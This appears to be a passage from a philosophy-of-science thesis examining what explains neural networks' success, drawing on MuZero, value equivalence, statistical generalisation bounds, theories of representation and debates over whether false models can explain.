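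Survival also seems to be no evidence of future success. Suppose 1,024 networks answer ten yes-or-no questions at random. On average, one of them gets all ten right, and a developer who keeps that one has a network with a perfect record. On the next ten questions, it will get five right on average. K. Brad Wray, who defends van Fraassen's explanation, replies that nobody is surprised when a species that has survived so far goes on surviving, unless its environment changes or new competitors arrive. But the lucky network fails even though its environment has not changed. Wray's reply therefore works only if there is some reason to think that the survivor was not just lucky.

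Kok Yong Lee offers a different reply, which *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science* describes and criticises. Biologists explain an elephant's long nose both by its genes and by a history in which long-nosed elephants did better. Lee thinks truth and selection complement each other in the same way when they explain the success of science, with truth as the mechanism and selection as the history. The paper objects that two explanations can complement each other only if both are correct. For example, nobody says that Zeus's anger complements colliding air masses as an explanation of lightning. Wray doesn't accept that truth explains success, so he wouldn't accept that it complements selection.

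Lee's division works better for networks than for theories, because everyone agrees that some mechanism in the weights produces the answers. The dispute is over whether the developers have described that mechanism correctly, and selection does not show whether they have.

Training history can also explain more than the club's rule can. The club admits people whose hair is already red, but gradient descent changes the weights of one network step by step, so the history of those changes helps explain why this network gives right answers. Bench-Capon partly explained his 99% scores this way, but his explanation depended on the fact that ineligible claimants in the data usually failed several conditions. An explanation based on survival alone would have applied equally well to a network that had learned every condition.

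### Many paths to one result

In *Equilibrium Explanation* (1983), the philosopher Elliott Sober described explanations that leave out the actual history. His example is R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. If females outnumber males, the average son has more offspring than the average daughter, because every child has one father and one mother. Parents who tend to have sons then get more grandchildren, and males become more common. The reverse happens if males outnumber females. As long as sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, the population moves towards equal numbers from a wide range of starting points, so a biologist can explain today's ratio without knowing what it was in the past.

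Gradient descent sometimes reaches the same result from different starting points. In a network with a single weight and a bowl-shaped loss, each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by the same factor, which depends on the curvature and step size. If the factor is 0.8, the weight is within 0.002 of the minimum after 50 steps, whether it started 100 above or 100 below. A good explanation of where the weight ends up can therefore omit where it started.

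Training a larger network can lead to many different solutions, which may share some properties and differ in others. Five training runs of ST-Gumbel, a network that learns to build its own parse trees, reached about the same accuracy with trees that agreed only half the time, so no particular set of trees is needed to explain that accuracy. An explanation based on what the runs share therefore has an advantage over one that cites the content of a single network's states. But it doesn't explain how a given run gets a given sentence right, and that run may well depend on its own odd trees.

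An equilibrium explanation also needs an argument that something pushes the system back toward equilibrium. Fisher had one, but nobody has given a comparable argument for ST-Gumbel, so the agreement between its runs is still unexplained. Sometimes training hasn't settled. One model competing with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model lost about half its accuracy on test Sudokus within two passes through the training data, so its best score depends on when the researchers stopped training.

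### A guarantee from the test set

Statistics can supply the assurance that survival lacked. Suppose a network's true accuracy, its long-run share of right answers on cases from some source, is $p$. Developers test it on $n$ independent cases from that source and measure $\hat{p}$. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

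$$P\big(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 cases,

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.689}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0136$$

Measured accuracy therefore lies within about 1.4 percentage points of true accuracy, regardless of how the network works internally. A network that answers at random has almost no chance of scoring 97% on such a test.

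The guarantee requires that the developers fix the network before they see the test cases. If they try 1,000 networks on the same cases and report the best, the 0.05 chance of error has to be shared among all 1,000, and the margin grows to 2.3 points. The guarantee also applies only to cases from the same source as the test cases. Bench-Capon used 2,000 held-out cases, which gives a margin of 3.0 points, so his score of 99.25% implied a true accuracy of at least 96.2%. His networks scored much lower on claimants who failed exactly one condition, which is consistent with the guarantee because those cases came from a different source.

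Hoeffding's inequality shows that the network's success is real, but it doesn't explain why the network does well. The margin would be the same for a network that applies all six conditions, for one that ignores two, and for a coin, which would score 50% give or take 1.4 points. A calculation that applies equally to 50% and 97% can't explain why a network scores 97%. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, notes that claims can be accurate and well supported without explaining anything, and that an explanation answers a why-question about a particular phenomenon. The inequality does answer the question of why the network did about as well on a second test set as on the first.

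A related bound comes closer to explaining success on new cases. Suppose training can produce any of $M$ different networks. With 95% confidence, the accuracy of every one of them on $n$ training examples lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. If $M$ is small enough, this explains why good performance in training carries over to new cases, since there were too few candidates for one to fit the examples by luck. For large networks the bound is usually useless. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million weights. At 32 bits each, $\ln M$ is about 599 million, and with 1,000 examples $\varepsilon$ comes to about 547, although two accuracies can't differ by more than 1. To explain why such a network generalises, we need to know more about which of those settings training tends to reach.

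### A model that need not resemble the world

An explanation can also be about what a network's states do without crediting them with a picture of the world. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a good case because its developers never claimed such a picture. Its predecessor AlphaZero received the rules of Go, chess and shogi and used them to look ahead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, had MuZero learn a model of the game and look ahead in that. It has three parts:

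$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined move $a^k$, and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ takes a hidden state and predicts a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which is the total reward expected from that state on.

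Training compares MuZero's predictions with the rewards received, the later results and the moves its search preferred, but never compares a hidden state with the real board. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that the state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and beat the previous best system in 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the real rules, even when searches lasted 10 seconds, about 100 times longer than in training.

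Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offered a theory of why this can work. Planning methods often update the value of a state $s$ by averaging over what happens next:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

Here $A$ is a move chosen by policy $\pi$, $S'$ is the state that follows, $v$ assigns a value to every state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every combination of a policy and a value function from those sets.

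For example, suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. Both rooms are worth 10, going through the door earns nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The correct update is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A model in which the door always leads to the red room is false, but it also gives 9, so a planner that uses it does just as well. If the red room were worth 12 and the blue room 8, the correct update would still be 9, but the false model would give 10.8. Each additional policy or value function can rule out more false models, and Grimm and colleagues proved that enough policies and value functions rule out every model except a perfect model of the environment.

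The theory therefore explains how a planner can succeed with a false model, provided that the model's errors don't affect the values the planner needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as a misspecification suited to the task. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a measure of how far the model is from value equivalence for the policy that MuZero follows. This result concerns the training objective, which a trained network may not fully achieve.

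### How good is MuZero's model?

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a series of moves with the rewards from the real game.

For the agents' own policies, the errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones, even within the 10 steps (five in Breakout) that training covered. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policies that supplied their training data. The errors were larger for moves the agent was unlikely to make. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because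 a search can't discover a better policy if the model underestimates its value.

MuZero's search grows a tree of imagined moves. At each point it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after that move, $n(a)$ counts how often the search has tried it, $N$ counts all tries from that point, and $c$ is nearly constant. The policy prior $\pi(a)$ is the network's own prediction of which move to make. An untried move with a prior of 0.9 gets 90 times the bonus of one with a prior of 0.01. To see what the model contributes, He and colleagues took away the predicted values, so that the search had to judge positions by playing random moves inside the model. They ran it with the prior and with all moves equally favoured.

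| Task | Search without the policy prior | Search with the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | partly works, far worse than with the real dynamics | somewhat better than the prior alone |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | somewhat better than the prior alone |
| Breakout | fails completely | no better than the prior alone |

In AlphaZero, the prior mainly saves time, since the real rules are accurate for every move. In MuZero, it also keeps the search to moves for which the model is accurate. Measurements in Cart Pole support this, because the imagined games had smaller errors with the prior than without it. He and colleagues speculate that MuZero succeeds largely because the model gives it a better way to compute values and policies, and less because planning finds new ones.

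That may not hold for MuZero in general. The random play ran for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, but training had covered only 10, so the test required more of the model than MuZero normally does. The three tasks also didn't include a board game, and in Go the learned model performed well in long searches.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested how well MuZero's hidden states depict the game. They trained MuZero together with a decoder that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. In Go and Gomoku, the reconstructed boards stayed accurate for a few imagined moves and then blurred. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't reconstruct the ball even from the hidden state for the current screen. Training with a decoder pushes the hidden states towards depicting the game, so ordinary MuZero's states may depict even less. The decoder training made no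 consistent difference to how well MuZero played, which suggests that MuZero doesn't need a more accurate picture of the game.

Guei and colleagues explain how the search can still work when the model drifts. It uses values averaged over many imagined positions, and in Go the errors partly cancel because some values are too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. A bias that affects all moves equally wouldn't change which one looks best, though they didn't measure this. The tolerance for drift has limits, since performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell when the search ran to thousands of simulations per move.

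In Gomoku, MuZero's search includes moves after the game is over. In one tree, White completes a row of five after Black has already won, and the predicted value still favours Black. No legal game contains such a position, but the state still encodes Black's win, which is all the search needs. MuZero's success in these games can thus be explained without assuming that it represents the board accurately. Its value predictions are good enough for the moves to which the prior assigns high probability, and averaging often limits the effect of errors on other moves.

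### What does citing a representation add?

This explanation still mentions content, since a value prediction is about future reward. We could instead describe MuZero as doing arithmetic on lists of numbers, without mentioning reward. Philosophers disagree about what that description would miss. A useful test for their views is a state that can be decoded but that the network doesn't use, like the one in the simple network of Geiger and colleagues.

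Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that the content of representations explains successful behaviour. For example, a list of a robot's voltages explains why its wheels stop turning, but not why it stops before reaching the wall in rooms of many shapes, or why it crashes when dust causes a false sensor reading. To explain these, we need to say that one of the robot's states represents the distance to the wall, and that the dust makes this representation wrong. In Shea's theory, a state has the content that helps explain how the system achieves outcomes that evolution, learning or a similar process has stabilised. On this view, a state that carries information but isn't used by the network explains none of its success, so it doesn't represent anything for that task.

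William Ramsey sets a stricter standard in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He thinks a state counts as a representation only if it does a recognisably representational job. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement makes the gun fire, but saying that the pin represents the trigger adds nothing to the explanation. An unused state also fails this standard, since it does even less than the pin. Ramsey's argument casts doubt on many states that networks do use as well, because a node that responds to bone spurs and triggers a diagnosis might work only as the firing pin does. He accepts map-like models as representations, because their parts stand in for parts of the world while the system solves a problem. MuZero's dynamics function is a good candidate, since it takes the place of the game during the search.

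Paul Churchland held a related view, that relations between a trained network's states mirror relations in its task and that the network's processing is sensitive to them. Townsend (2023) tested this view on small networks in *Representation in Neural Networks*. Networks that sorted colours arranged their states consistently, in a way that matched human judgements of colour. Networks that recognised faces arranged their states differently from one network to the next, and not always in line with ordinary ideas of which faces look alike. The colour results support Churchland, but a match in structure doesn't by itself show that the network uses that structure, as Ramsey requires.

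Robert Cummins separates a representation's content from its use. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he distinguishes what a representation depicts from its target, the thing it is supposed to depict on a given occasion. A driver who uses a map of York to get around Leeds has an accurate map but applies it to the wrong target. If use determined content, the map would become a map of Leeds as soon as she used it as one, and her mistake would be hard to describe. Accuracy also differs from effectiveness, since a simplified map may get her home sooner than a precise one that is too detailed to read while driving. In 2006, Cummins and colleagues argued that a representation can have content that its owner can't yet use. For example, a map represents distances even if its owner can't yet read the scale and uses it only for street names.

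On Cummins's view, the unused state can have content, although that content explains nothing about the present output. This view has the advantage that it can explain later learning. If developers retrain the last layer and the network quickly learns to use the state, one explanation is that the information was already there. Shea can say that the state carried information that only later became content. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions about the network, so experiments with probes or swaps are unlikely to settle the matter.

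Frances Egan holds that the computation explains what a system does, and that everyday content is a gloss on it. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she discusses David Marr's theory of early vision, in which the visual system computes a mathematical function of the light reaching the eye. We describe the output as marking edges because, in our surroundings, sharp changes in light often come from the edges of objects. If they came from shadows instead, the mechanism would compute the same function, but we would describe its output differently. The gloss is useful because it connects the mathematics to our original question of how people see objects. By that standard, calling the unused state "distance" is an idle gloss, because it doesn't connect the computation to anything the network achieves.

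On all four views, therefore, developers can't cite a state to explain the output if later computation ignores it. The differences between the views matter more for states that a network does use. In Lunar Lander, MuZero's search works when it stays with moves whose value the model predicts well and fails when it explores other moves. That pattern supports Shea, because it relates the model's numbers to rewards in the real game, and a description of the arithmetic alone would leave the pattern out. Egan can accept the pattern and still call "value" a gloss, chosen because we wanted to know why MuZero wins. On either view, the word "value" is justified only because researchers compared the predictions with real rewards and changed how the search used them.

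## Can an account explain success if it misdescribes the mechanism?

MuZero can win with an inaccurate model of the game. Similarly, a mistaken account of why a design should work may still lead developers to a good design, but it doesn't follow that the account explains the design's success. Philosophers disagree about whether false descriptions can explain, and their arguments suggest a test for developers' accounts.

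### Matching the parts

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism that produces it. The model's variables must correspond to real parts, activities or features of their organisation, and the dependencies between variables to causal relations. In the network that adds three digits, an account that only predicts the totals does not meet this requirement. An account that mentions $s = a + b$ meets it if some state holds $s$ and the later layers compute the total from that state.

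To show that prediction isn't enough, Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, cites Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen emits, in nanometres:

$$\lambda = 364.56\,\frac{n^2}{n^2 - 4}$$

For $n = 3$, Balmer's formula gives 656.2 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line, but it contains nothing about atoms. Craver argues that an explanation must also let us work out what would happen if conditions changed, so the dispute is not just over the word "explain". A good description of the atom lets us work out what a strong magnetic field would do to the red line, and Balmer's formula does not.

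A model can also describe the wrong mechanism. Two sliding rods marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver distinguishes how-possibly models, which are conjectures about how something might work, from how-actually models, which describe how it does work. He also warns that filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide that nobody knows what a part does. "Guide" is a similar term when developers write that one module guides another without saying what passes between them or how it changes the second module's output.

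Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the mechanists' method to deep networks. Researchers break a network's task into smaller functions, find the components that perform them, and then rebuild the mechanism. One of his examples is an OpenAI study by Cammarata and colleagues (2021) of curve-detecting nodes in the image network InceptionV1. They traced how simpler detectors combine into line detectors and then into curve detectors, and set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this description. The handmade detectors responded much like the trained ones. This shows only that the described mechanism could produce the behaviour; the evidence that InceptionV1 works this way comes from tracing its own connections.

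Strict mechanists might object that such an account leaves out the hardware, since most networks run as matrix calculations on ordinary chips and have no physical nodes. Rabiza accepts this and describes the accounts as mechanism sketches. The omission seems harmless for explaining accuracy, because the same network normally gives the same answers on different chips.

### False assumptions that do no harm

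Leaving something out is different from getting it wrong, but physicists often explain things with assumptions they know to be false. Such assumptions are called idealisations. A textbook explanation of gas pressure starts with $N$ molecules of mass $m$ in a box of length $L$ and volume $V$. A molecule that hits the end wall at speed $v_x$ and bounces back changes its momentum by $2mv_x$, and it returns after a time $2L/v_x$. Its average force on the wall is therefore $mv_x^2/L$, and the pressure from all the molecules is

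$$P = \frac{Nm}{V}\,\overline{v_x^2}$$

where the bar marks an average over the molecules.

The derivation assumes that molecules cross the box without hitting one another. In ordinary air they travel only about 70 nanometres between collisions, so almost none of them crosses even a small box without a collision. The formula is still accurate. Over a period too short for collisions to matter, the number of molecules that hit the wall depends on how many are near it and how fast they are moving. In a gas that has settled down, collisions leave both unchanged on average. Adding up the momentum changes gives the same formula without the false assumption.

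This second derivation justifies the distortion, and we can also use it to tell when the distortion is no longer justified. Van der Waals's equation allows for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. For nitrogen at 27 °C and normal pressure, the correction is less than 0.1%. If we squeeze the gas into 1/400 of that volume at the same temperature, the simple theory predicts 400 bar and van der Waals's equation about 700. Whether the distortion is justified also depends on what we want to explain. Without collisions, the smell of perfume would cross a room in a fraction of a second, so an explanation of how smells spread can't ignore them.

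Philosophers who defend false models differ about how such models explain. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls a model's false assumptions felicitous falsehoods, which help us by drawing attention to features the model shares with the real system. Alisa Bokulich, in *How Scientific Models Can Explain* (2011), goes further, allowing explanations to cite things that don't exist. Real electrons don't move in definite orbits, as they do in Bohr's model of the atom, but she thinks the model explains hydrogen's spectrum while Balmer's formula only describes it. She requires that an explanatory model correctly show how the phenomenon would change if conditions changed, and that scientists be able to justify applying it to the case.

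In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss a model in which particles hop between the points of a grid. The model reproduces the flow of real fluids, although no fluid is built like that. In their view, the explanation comes from a mathematical argument that the differences between the grid and a real fluid don't affect the flow, and they deny that such models explain by resembling the systems they represent.

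The same dispute has arisen in neuroscience. *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (Kaplan, 2011) argues that computational models explain to the extent that they describe mechanisms. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta, 2014) replies that some computations have many possible biological mechanisms, so examining any one of them adds little to the explanation. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2014) argues that the mechanists' framework can't accommodate one mathematical explanation in the field, which Ross compares to Batterman's minimal models. According to Ross, Kaplan and Craver also hold that models explain more as they include more relevant detail. The restriction to relevant detail narrows the gap between the two sides, since a detail that makes no difference to the phenomenon isn't relevant to explaining it.

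### Design rationales

Both sides can therefore accept the gas explanation in some form. It makes a false assumption about collisions, but it explains the gas's behavior by the molecules' momentum, which is real. When a developers' account fails, the error is usually more serious, because the false part is what was supposed to explain the network's success.

An account that misdescribes the mechanism may still be a design rationale, the reasoning that led developers to build the system. In the nineteenth century, officials built London's great sewers largely to remove foul smells, which many of them believed spread disease. The sewers helped end cholera in the city by keeping sewage out of the drinking water. The belief about smells helps explain why London built the sewers, but not why cholera disappeared. It also wrongly implies that perfuming the sewage would also have helped end cholera.

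The internal covariate shift account of batch normalisation is in the same position. It implies that making the layer inputs unsteady again should remove most of the benefit, but doing so didn't. The false claim can't be a harmless simplification, because the account includes no other cause of the benefit. A defender could follow Bokulich and restrict the account to networks where it holds, such as those with S-shaped activation curves, but that would need an experiment that changes only the shift in such networks. A defender could also reinterpret "reducing shift" as keeping activations at a convenient scale, which may well help, but that is a new account and needs its own tests.

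The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a less clear case because part of its developers' account may be true. Separating slow from fast processing seems to help on Sudoku, so a defender could call the planner and worker an idealised picture of processes that run at different speeds. But that would give up the developers' claim that the division into two modules causes the performance, and simpler networks do as well or better without it. In the gas explanation, by contrast, we can show that collisions make no difference because nobody had claimed that their absence causes the pressure. The defender is left with a narrower explanation that doesn't involve planning, namely that a slow path to the answer limits memorising.

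A developers' account can contain falsehoods and still explain a network's success if its true parts are enough to explain that success and there is independent evidence that the false parts don't matter. Developers could provide this evidence by replacing the questionable part with a more accurate description and checking that the account still predicts the effects of ablations and swaps.

### Learning about the world from a network

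Scientists also use neural networks to understand things such as diseases and the weather. Here the network is itself a model of the phenomenon, and how well it matches the world is in doubt, so even a correct account of its inner workings may not be enough to understand the phenomenon.

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity, our inability to follow how the model reaches its output. She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counter sit on a grid and a counter moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board becomes segregated even though every counter would tolerate being in a minority. The model shows how segregation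 could arise from mild preferences. To show that it does arise this way, researchers need evidence about why real people move, which the code can't provide.

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- A network that classifies photographs of skin for melanoma has a strong link, because dermatologists already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer.
- Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, has a weaker one. It predicted many diseases well but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test revealed little. The network may partly track doctors' decisions instead of the causes of disease.
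- A network that judged sexual orientation from dating-site photographs has the weakest. Given five photographs of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women, and its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But it also responded to grooming and to conventions for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with that theory.

The comparison shows that evidence from outside a network matters a great deal. It is a weaker reason to set opacity aside, because we have to know that the last network responds to grooming before we can tell that its link to hormones is weak. Sullivan agrees that we need some idea of which features a network uses, and suggests finding them with methods that highlight influential parts of an image. Her claim is best read as saying that we can stop looking inside a network once we know enough to check the link.

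Boge, who described the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, thinks networks lack something that even a crude model has. Compare the equation for a weight on a spring with friction:

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + 2\gamma\,\frac{dx}{dt} + \omega^2 x = 0$$

In the equation for a weight on a damped spring, $x$ is the weight's displacement, $\gamma$ measures the friction and $\omega$ the stiffness of the spring relative to the weight. In a typical neural network, by contrast, scientists assign a meaning only to the inputs and outputs, and the network's weights are numbers that training adjusts. Boge therefore calls deep learning models instruments that predict without explaining. Schelling's model includes unrealistic assumptions about neighbours, but people can test these or defend them as harmless. The network's weights can't be idealisations in this way because they don't stand for anything.

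Boge allows that people can gain understanding with a network's help. They have to interpret its data, work out what the trained network represents, and use background knowledge to connect this to a mechanism in the world. His argument shows that developers don't give the weights a meaning in advance, but training may still produce states with content that experiments can reveal.

Eamon Duede takes a more favourable view in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023). He argues that a trained network represents its target as a whole, in a highly idealised form. That would explain why a network can model the weather even if no single node stands for a cloud. But to use an idealised model in an explanation, we have to know roughly what it distorts and why the distortion doesn't matter. We know this for the ideal gas model, but we usually know neither for a trained network.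 So even if Duede's view establishes that a network represents the weather, it may leave open whether the network explains a storm.

### What it takes to understand a prediction

Suppose a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), asks when scientists who have only trained and run the network understand why the storm occurs. Drawing on several theories of understanding, he sets these conditions:

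1. They have an explanation, which he takes to be an argument that cites something like a law, cause or mechanism and contains nothing irrelevant.
2. The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
3. They accept it.
4. They can reason with it, for example about what would have happened in different conditions.
5. They have good grounds for accepting it.

The first condition is already a problem. From the network alone, the scientists can construct only this argument: the earlier weather was such and such, later weather depends on earlier weather in the way the network calculates, and so there will be a storm. The second premise may contain a hidden law of nature, but they don't know whether it does. They lack an informative description of what the network does with facts about the weather. Beisbart doesn't think complexity is the main problem either. A conventional weather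 simulation is also too complicated for anyone to follow in full, but scientists know that it contains the laws of fluid flow because they put them there.

Beisbart considers an apparent counterexample by Lemos and colleagues (2023), who trained a network on planetary orbits and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. They had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart sums this up as "explanation in, explanation out". The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues studied had no such built-in physics and yielded no consistent law. The contrast suggests that the built-in physics mattered, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

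Beisbart adds that the network must use the explanatory information it contains. He has no objection in principle to inferring from success alone that a network contains an explanation, if the network succeeds over an extremely broad range of cases, but he thinks current networks are too narrow for this argument.

People can also learn from a network by running it repeatedly. In a study by Knüsel and Baumberger (2020), a simpler kind of learned model reproduced recent global warming only when its inputs included the human contribution to the Earth's energy balance. This is evidence that human activity is a cause, provided the model is accurate and no other relevant factor changes along with the input. Beisbart accepts such uses but points out that identifying one cause does not come close to providing a full explanation.

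### Can a good design replace inspection?

Beisbart sets aside networks designed for a specific problem, the ones that Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), thinks may qualify as scientific representations. For Kieval, a scientific representation is a model that justifies inferences about its target. Scientists normally justify such inferences by interpreting the parts of a model using what they know about the target, as with $\gamma$ and friction. Users of a generic network skip this step and adopt its output as a claim about the world. Kieval worries that if we counted this as representation too, the word would mean very little.

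Kieval's alternative is indirect characterisation, in which scientists use theory to restrict what the network can learn instead of interpreting its parts. If the restrictions suit the problem, they have some reason to believe that the network's states track real structure, even if nobody can read those states. He stresses that this reason is defeasible, meaning that further evidence can overturn it.

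Sullivan and Beisbart disagree largely because they ask different questions. Given a network that predicts floods from rainfall, Sullivan would ask what hydrologists know about the link between the two, and Beisbart would ask whether the network's users can state and use an explanation of a particular flood. Both could agree that the network shows that floods can be predicted from rainfall, and that this alone doesn't explain that flood. But they disagree about what more the users need. Sullivan thinks outside evidence can be enough once users have a general idea of how the network works, while Beisbart says that strong evidence for a correlation still leaves open whether the network contains an explanation. Beisbart seems right about explaining a single prediction, and Sullivan about using a network to identify causes worth studying further.

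Boge and Duede disagree about whether a network can represent its target when its individual parts have no assigned meaning. Kieval's view falls between theirs because he thinks the answer depends on how scientists designed the network. Beisbart requires evidence that a network contains and uses an explanation, but Kieval thinks a suitable design can justify inferences without such evidence. He also thinks that probes and patching, in an important sense, explain the wrong thing, since they explain the network and not the world.

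His main example is weaker than he suggests. He says AlphaFold 2 requires its estimated distances to fit together like the sides of triangles, but its triangle updates only encourage this. Designing a network to encourage a certain content doesn't guarantee that the content will be there. The module networks that reason about photographs were also designed from a theory, yet their `find` module often failed to find the named objects.

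If it is missing, Kieval's proposal isn't refuted, but the network loses the support that its design gave it. An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 80% of networks built on a good theory develop the intended states, compared with 20% of generic ones. A swap test gives a positive result for 90% of the networks that have these states and 10% of those that don't. The probability that a theory-based network has them after failing the test is

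$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

while for a generic network that passes it is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

With these numbers, one test is enough to reverse the ranking. Probes and swaps are therefore relevant to Kieval's question, since they can defeat or strengthen the justification he takes from the design. For relatives of AlphaFold, they have mostly strengthened it, because changing the distances in those networks' states changes the shapes they predict.

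Other designs rule out this kind of divergence, but a property that a design guarantees may still explain little of the network's success, as with energy conservation in Hamiltonian networks. Kieval could claim support from accurate predictions only if he also had evidence that the constraint he cites contributed to them.
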